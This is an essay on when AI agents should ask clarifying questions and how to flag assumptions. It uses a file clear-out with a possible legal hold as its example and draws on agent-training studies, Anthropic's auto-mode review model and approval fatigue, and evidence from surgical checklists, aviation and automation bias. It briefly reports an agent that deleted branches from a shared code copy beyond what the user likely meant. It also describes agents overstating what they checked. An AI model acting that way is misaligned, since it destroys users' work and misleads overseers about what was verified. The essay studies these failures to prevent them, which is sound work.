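Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it 0.3 for each question that aimed at a real gap and penalizing it 0.1 for each that did not. They added a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and a model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks.

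Counting only the rewards for single questions, the agent should ask whenever the chance of finding a real gap is above one in four. A question that finds one adds 0.3 to the reward and a question that doesn't subtracts 0.1, so the expected gain and loss are equal at that point (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75). A fixed threshold makes sense in a test where every gap causes the task to fail, but in ordinary work, where some gaps matter more than others, it would lead the agent to ask about file names too often and about legal holds too rarely.

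Instructions can also help, but the same wording does not work in every harness. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran some of the tasks in commercial harnesses. Telling the agent that it must ask, together with other changes, raised the share of tasks it passed from 7% to 53% in Codex with GPT-5.5. In Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, the best version raised the share only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed its permission to resolve a gap by looking at the existing code. All these tasks required questions, so the study does not show how many needless questions the same instructions would produce when a request is complete.

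CLEAT, the training method of Huang, Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to measuring the value of information directly. During training, the researchers stop a task partway and continue it several times from there. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it proceeds as usual. The difference in average results is the value of the question for that agent. A small program learns to predict this difference, and afterwards the agent asks only when the prediction is positive. The researchers also use these results to train the agent to do the task and use the answers.

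This comparison avoids crediting a question for a task the agent would have finished anyway. It also accounts for the agent's abilities, because asking helps less once a model has learned to guess well. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues instead directed the training towards questions that revealed the most about the user, success on a set of airline service tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% they got with no such direction. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

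On one test, a small model trained with CLEAT asked questions about 85.6% of the vague requests. An agent that always asked would score 100% on this measure, so a high rate alone is little evidence that a model knows when to ask. Across both vague requests and complete ones, on which the agent should not ask, the model decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time, up from 65.7% before training. Because 83.95% is lower than 85.6%, the model must have done somewhat worse on complete requests than on vague ones.

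The agent also recovered only 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, so it often asked without learning everything it needed. The method requires many continuations of the same task with the same user, which is possible with a simulated user but hardly with the manager.

### When to put the question

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 84 of the tasks from LHAW. They sent the agent a message with the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it usually needed with the full instruction. The agents could not ask questions themselves. The researchers also ran each task with the full instruction from the start, and with the missing information never supplied, for a total of more than 6,000 runs across four models.

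They expected an answer to help less the more work the agent had already done on a wrong assumption. A wrong goal spoils nearly all later work, while a missing input, such as which data source to use, affects only some steps. They conclude that answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after the first 10% of the work, while answers about inputs keep theirs until about 50%. The table shows the success rates that support these conclusions, again counting a task as a success if any of three attempts passed.

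| Missing | Tasks | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Online tools | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Goal | Code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input | Online tools | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Input | Code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
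| Limit or threshold | Code repair | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The steep fall in the value of an answer about the goal appears only in the online-tool tasks, and that result comes from 18 combinations of task and model. In code repair, an answer about the goal still helped a great deal after 90% of the work. The claim about inputs is also weak. When the answer came after 30% or 50% of the work, success with the online tools was only 0.03 higher than with no answer, a difference of about one case in the 28 tested. The office tasks add little evidence because agents seldom completed them even with the full instruction.

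According to the paper's abstract, any answer given after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. But in the paper's table, late answers always helped with code repair. Late answers about inputs may have done harm in the online-tool tasks, but the numbers are small. The safest conclusion is that earlier answers are generally better, and how much better depends on the work. The online-tool tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that started with the wrong tool had little room to recover.

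The agents that could ask questions did not ask early. In a separate set of 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models now have successors.

Asking every question at the start would not work either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of a database task without access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, because it couldn't see most of what was missing until it looked at the data. Similarly, the manager's agent can't ask which of two folders she means until it has found the second one.

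The two results are compatible if the agent inspects the folder before it changes anything. Reading the folder doesn't commit the agent to any action, so it can still ask in time afterward. A question about the hold keeps its full value until the agent permanently deletes the first held file, and has no value once the agent has deleted them all.

### The cost of too many questions

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking the person a question. It interrupts her, holds up the work until she replies, and erodes her trust if the agent asks too often. The 15 minutes in the calculation have to cover all three, though typing "yes, the Hartley files" takes a few seconds.

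Gulati and colleagues cite two studies of interruption. Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that an interruption's effect on a person's work depends on when it comes, and in 2008 Mark, Gudith and Klocke measured the burden of recovering from badly timed ones. In the doughnut experiment described earlier, participants forgot the cleaning step more than three times as often when an interruption came just before it. A question from the agent could therefore make the manager forget something in her own work. The agent usually can't see what she is doing, but it can at least avoid sending her six questions over an afternoon.

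Asking often also makes each question less effective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, as cited earlier, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, launched in March 2026, a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

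Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence of this fatigue than the approval rate does. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

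The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. But neither fact easily explains the decline during a session. A permission request with a q of 0.136 would reduce the expected loss from the legal hold only from 2.00 to 1.73 hours, even if answering took no time. With a q of 0.05, the loss would still be 1.90 hours.

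People seem to pay more attention to questions about the whole job than to questions about single actions. Anthropic reports that users now approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Some of that difference must exist because plans give people more to disagree with. Still, it supports asking the manager to approve one plan for the clear-out instead of each deletion.

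A second model can also spare the user needless questions. In auto mode, most actions go ahead without a prompt. When the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route, and it returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's study, this review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The reviewing model should block actions similar to the clear-out, such as when an agent asked to "clean up old branches" deleted branches from the shared copy of the code, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

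An agent with several worthwhile questions can save time by sending them together. If the interruption takes 12 of the 15 minutes and the answer takes three, three separate questions would take 45 minutes of the manager's time, while three in one message would take 21. Each question should still be on its own line, because a person who gets several in one sentence may answer only the last. Pu and colleagues found that compound questions were the most common fault in how agents asked.

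For the clear-out, the agent would first read the folder, the retention policy, the scheduled jobs and any register of legal holds. It would then send the manager one message, ideally on Thursday while she is still at her desk. The message would propose a cut-off date, list the files it affects, and ask whether to delete or archive them and whether any are under a legal hold that isn't in the register. While it waits, the agent can prepare the list and check for duplicates, since neither depends on her answers. If she hasn't replied by Friday's migration, it should leave the exports where they are and let the company pay to move them.

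## How to flag an omission so that it is caught

An agent can carry on and flag what it has assumed, instead of guessing silently or stopping to ask. In the earlier comparison, a flag was worth sending only if the manager had a good chance of reading it in time. A flag is a kind of reminder, and researchers know a fair amount about which reminders people act on.

### What makes a reminder work

Reason proposed five criteria for a good reminder. It should be conspicuous enough to catch the person's attention at the critical moment, and close in time and place to the step it concerns. It should give the context (when and where to do the step) and the content (what to do). It should also let the person check off items to see whether any are left.

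He also ran two small studies of reminders. Albert summarised them for the journal that published the paper. In one, 147 undergraduates listed how they remembered things they had to do, most often with sticky notes, diary entries and lists. In the other, ten academic psychologists judged how well these methods met the five criteria. Neither study tested whether reminders that meet more of the criteria prevent more omissions.

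Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read 1,299 reports that US airline staff submitted voluntarily in 2001. They found 75 memory failures by pilots, 74 of which involved forgetting to do something the pilot had intended to do. They argue that a good cue brings the particular intention to mind and is hard to miss when the time comes to act. One pilot started a clock as a reminder to turn off two fuel pumps, but it had no alarm, and the tank was empty before the pilot looked at the clock.

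A cue can also come too early. Thirteen of the crews landed without clearance, nearly always because they had forgotten to switch their radio to the control tower. Controllers usually tell crews to switch at once, but in the reports that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller told them to switch later in the approach, and they forgot. The manager could likewise read a flag on Thursday morning, agree that she must check with the legal department, and forget to do so before the files go on Friday.

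Studies of everyday habits support this. According to *What influences the selection of contextual cues*, plans work best when they include both the cue and the task, and cues that appear at the right moment are more reliable than cues that are always visible. A permanent notice that "the agent may make mistakes" neither pairs a cue with a task nor appears at the right moment.

### Rewriting a poor flag

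Suppose the agent ends a two-page report on the clear-out with this sentence:

> Some assumptions were made about file retention, so please review if necessary.

The manager would have no idea what to review. By then the files may also be gone. A better flag would reach her as a separate message after the agent has moved the exports to a holding folder, but before it has deleted any:

> **Before I delete 214 customer exports: are any under a legal hold?** I found no register of holds, so I have assumed that none are. The files are in a holding folder, and I will not delete them until you have answered both points. If I have no answer by noon on Friday, I will put them back so that they move with the rest of the drive.
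>
> 1. Files under a legal hold: none / these files / I don't know, ask:
> 2. I have counted files from before January 2024 as "old": correct / use this date instead:

| Reason's criterion | Poor flag | Rewritten flag |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | Last sentence of a long report | Separate message that opens with the question |
| Close to the step | Arrives after the deletion | Arrives before the deletion |
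| Context | None | The deletion, with a deadline of noon on Friday |
| Content | "Review if necessary" | Name the held files and confirm the date |
| Check | Nothing to check off | One line for each point |

In the new message, the agent flags the move to the holding folder, which anyone can undo, and asks about the deletion because it is permanent. The option "I don't know, ask" is for people like the deputy, who might otherwise choose "none" in good faith.

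### Three moments for a flag

The team could also catch the legal hold before the agent starts work. The manager might fill in a checklist when she hands over the task, or the agent might restate the task. The table compares both with a note in the final report, assuming that deletion is permanent.

| Omission | Checklist before the handover | Restatement before work starts | Note in the final report |
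|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold (forgotten) | Caught, if the list mentions holds | Caught, if the restatement has a line for holds | Too late |
| Nightly report (unknown) | Caught only if the list makes somebody search | Caught, if the agent has searched the scheduled jobs | Too late |
| Meaning of "old" (undecided) | Caught, if the list asks for a date | Caught, if the agent proposes a date | Too late |
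| Other folders (obvious) | Not worth an item | Caught, if the agent names the folders it will change | Too late, if it has deleted anything there |
| Write access (forgotten) | Caught, but she may forget again by Friday | Caught, but she may forget again by Friday | Caught when the step is due |

The order of work, which the manager has delegated, needs no flag at any of these moments.

Mentioning a permanent deletion in the final report can't save the files, but the agent should still do it because it may prompt the manager to call the lawyers sooner. The final report is the best place to flag the open write access. Closing that access is a post-completion step, and Chung and Byrne's research suggests that the reminder should come just before the step is due.

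### What surgery shows about checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The last check included counting needles and sponges and checking specimen labels, which surgeons could easily forget once the operation was over.

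The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

The checklist seemed to do much less in Ontario. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before and three months after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The range of uncertainty for deaths runs from a fall of about 20% in the odds to a rise of 3%, so the checklist may have saved some lives but is very unlikely to have halved deaths.

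One likely reason is that some teams completed the form without going through the list. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. But *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), which draws on interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, reports that teams reviewed the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not. Haynes and colleagues had checked what teams did, and found that the share of patients who received all six of the safety measures they tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, a real change in behaviour but far from 100%.

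Hospitals also introduced the list in different ways. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader, learned where its own practice was weak, and received a visit from the lead researchers. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report their use of the list publicly. Lack of training can't be the whole explanation, since 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme or special effort, though these may have varied in quality.

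Ontario also had less room to improve. About 61% of its operations were on patients who went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the earlier study's rate after the checklist was introduced.

Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes could have affected both results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies, none of which appears to be a randomised trial. This research suggests that a checklist can help when people stop and think about each item, and that a completed form is poor evidence that they did.

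A checklist for handing over tasks should therefore be hard to complete without thinking. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (Conroy, Faught and colleagues, 2023) advises hospital physicists to record actual values where they can, instead of only ticking a box. Similarly, the manager could fill in "Files to keep: ____" rather than tick "Legal holds considered". The guideline also advises limiting checklists to critical steps that are often missed, because too many lists lead to "checklist fatigue". It suggests considering a break after every ten items or fewer. A short list suits the agent too, since stating every requirement does not reliably help models.

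### Repeating the task back

Hospitals have also tested restatement when one doctor hands patients over to another. I-PASS, a programme for these handovers, is named after the initials of its five steps: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over summarises what they have heard, asks questions and repeats the main things to be done.

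*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports on I-PASS in nine children's hospital programmes, with 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions, and handovers took no longer than before.

The hospitals introduced the whole programme at once, including training and observation by senior doctors, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from repeating the plan back. Like the surgical studies, this one also compared periods before and after the change.

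Repeating an instruction back mainly catches misunderstandings. If a doctor forgets to mention an allergy, a colleague can repeat everything perfectly and still not know about it. The fixed headings are more likely to reveal the allergy, because a doctor who reaches "contingency planning" has to think about what could go wrong.

An agent's restatement could use headings in the same way:

> The goal is to remove customer exports from before January 2024 (214 files) by Friday's migration. I will work only in the "Customer exports" folder, and I will keep two of the files because a nightly report reads them. You have not mentioned any limits. I found no register of legal holds, and 11 files have no duplicate. My write access to the drive will need to be closed afterwards.

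This is much more useful than "I will clear out the old customer exports before Friday's migration", which the manager would approve because it repeats her own words. The agent must inspect the drive before it can write the better version. The line for legal holds also marks a gap that she would otherwise have no reason to notice, much like the markers that improved models' scores in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

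The user still has to read the flag. Conroy and colleagues describe a method in which one person calls out each item and a colleague confirms it, so that both know the colleague heard correctly and did the task. But the crew of Flight 1141 used much the same method, and the first officer confirmed that the flaps were set when they were not. A reply that names the files to keep is better evidence that the user read the flag than "OK" is.

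### When people rely on flags

A manager who gets used to good flags may stop looking for problems herself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect with 120 Australian medical students in their last two years. Each student used a simulated computer system to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Every patient's list included one drug clearly unsafe for that patient. Most of these errors were serious, and one could have been lethal.

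For three of the patients, the system gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking for errors. For another three, it gave a correct alert about the unsafe drug. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the unsafe drug and a false alert about a safe one. The students could look up every drug in a standard reference. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference.

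| Alerts | Scenarios in which students missed the unsafe drug | Scenarios in which students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students a great deal. But when the system failed, students missed far more unsafe drugs than they did without alerts, even though they had the same reference to consult. The study calls this automation bias, which means that people rely on the computer's alerts instead of looking carefully themselves.

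The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the missing alert alone, because every scenario with a missing alert also had a false one. The false alert may have drawn students' attention away from the unsafe drug. Similarly, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* lists finding one defect as one reason inspectors miss another close by. An agent that flags the cut-off date could distract the manager from the legal hold in the same way.

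These figures allow a rough estimate of how good flags must be to do more good than harm. Let s be the share of omissions that the agent flags. If people miss 8.3% of the flagged ones and 77.8% of the others, the share that gets through is

0.083s + 0.778(1 − s)

With no alerts, 49.1% of omissions were missed. Flagging lets fewer through only if the agent flags more than about 41% of them. The best method that Fox and colleagues tested for finding omissions in medical notes caught 36.9% of the faulty notes. At that rate, about 52% of omissions would get through, slightly more than with no flags. If the agent flagged 90%, about 15% would get through.

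The calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that people trust a poor system as much as a good one, but a manager whose agent kept missing things would presumably learn to check. Its rates also come from inexperienced students in a simulation where nobody could be harmed, and Lyell and colleagues warn that the rates in real hospitals will differ.

Better flags do not remove the problem, because people tend to rely more on a more accurate system and are then less able to spot its failures. Lyell and colleagues report that other researchers have had little success with training people about automation bias, showing them the system's failures, or prompting them to verify its advice.

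An agent should at least avoid implying that it has checked more than it has. A manager who reads "All checks passed" may stop thinking about legal holds. The agent could instead write "I searched the shared drive for legal holds but have no access to the legal department's email," so that she knows where else to look. General prompts to verify have achieved little, so the company should not depend on this wording to protect files that nobody can restore.

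Unlike the people running the doughnut machine, the students did not make measurably more errors when they were interrupted. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the students could resume easily because their half-finished orders were still on the screen. For the same reason, unanswered questions should stay visible instead of scrolling out of sight as the agent reports its progress.

### False alarms

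People can respond to a false alarm by obeying it or by learning to ignore later ones. The students mostly obeyed, leaving out a safe drug in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alert. In the clear-out, a false flag that leads the manager to keep a file usually costs the company little, since it only pays to move the file. A mistaken assurance that nothing uses the files is much more dangerous, because she may rely on it and approve the deletion.

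Ignoring alarms is the more familiar problem. Reason's chapter describes how false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems. Estimates of how often clinicians ignore safety notifications range from 49% to 96%. Clinicians may be right to ignore many of them, but a doctor who dismisses notifications all day can easily dismiss one that matters. The students in the experiment saw only a few alerts and had little time to tire of them.

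Requiring an answer helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will catch the problem. *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* concludes that reminders to health professionals are more likely to work if they appear without the person having to look for them, require a response, or both. Claude Code's permission requests do both, yet few testers in Anthropic's study refused the dangerous command, especially after many earlier requests. The agent should therefore require an answer only for the few assumptions that could do serious damage.

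### A procedure for flagging

Researchers have tested only parts of the following procedure with AI agents. Wen and colleagues counted how often agents stated an assumption, and Anthropic measured how people responded to plans and permission requests. Neither measured whether people read a stated assumption and corrected it in time. Most of the advice on timing and wording comes from medicine, aviation and laboratory studies of memory.

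| When | What to flag | In what words | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | Up to ten items that this kind of job often lacks | Blanks to fill in: "Files to keep: ____" | Surgery, with mixed results |
| After inspecting, before changing anything | The goal, context and limits as the agent understands them, including empty lines | "Legal holds: no register found" | Hospital handovers; users of Claude Code reject many of its plans, so some do read them |
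| Just before an act that nobody can undo | The assumption that would do the most damage if wrong, as a question | "Before I delete 214 files: are any under a legal hold?" | Aviation; Anthropic's study suggests that frequent requests wear out attention |
| In the final report | Choices that somebody can still reverse, and steps still to do | "I still have write access to the drive. Please remove it now" | Laboratory studies of post-completion steps |

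In each flag, the agent should say what is at risk, what it has assumed, and what the manager should do if the assumption is wrong, with a deadline if there is one. The assumption that would do the most harm if wrong should come first. The agent can leave out anything that would take the manager longer to read than to fix, such as the names of the report's files. If the agent can revoke its own write access, it should do so and tell the manager, who then doesn't have to remember to do it.

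A team can test its flags by occasionally planting a harmless wrong assumption in a report, such as a cut-off date that is off by a year, and counting how often the requester corrects it before the agent acts. During the test, the agent should move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them. If requesters correct only one in five of the planted errors, the team should assume that they would also miss a legal hold about four times in five, and should make the agent wait for an answer before it deletes anything.
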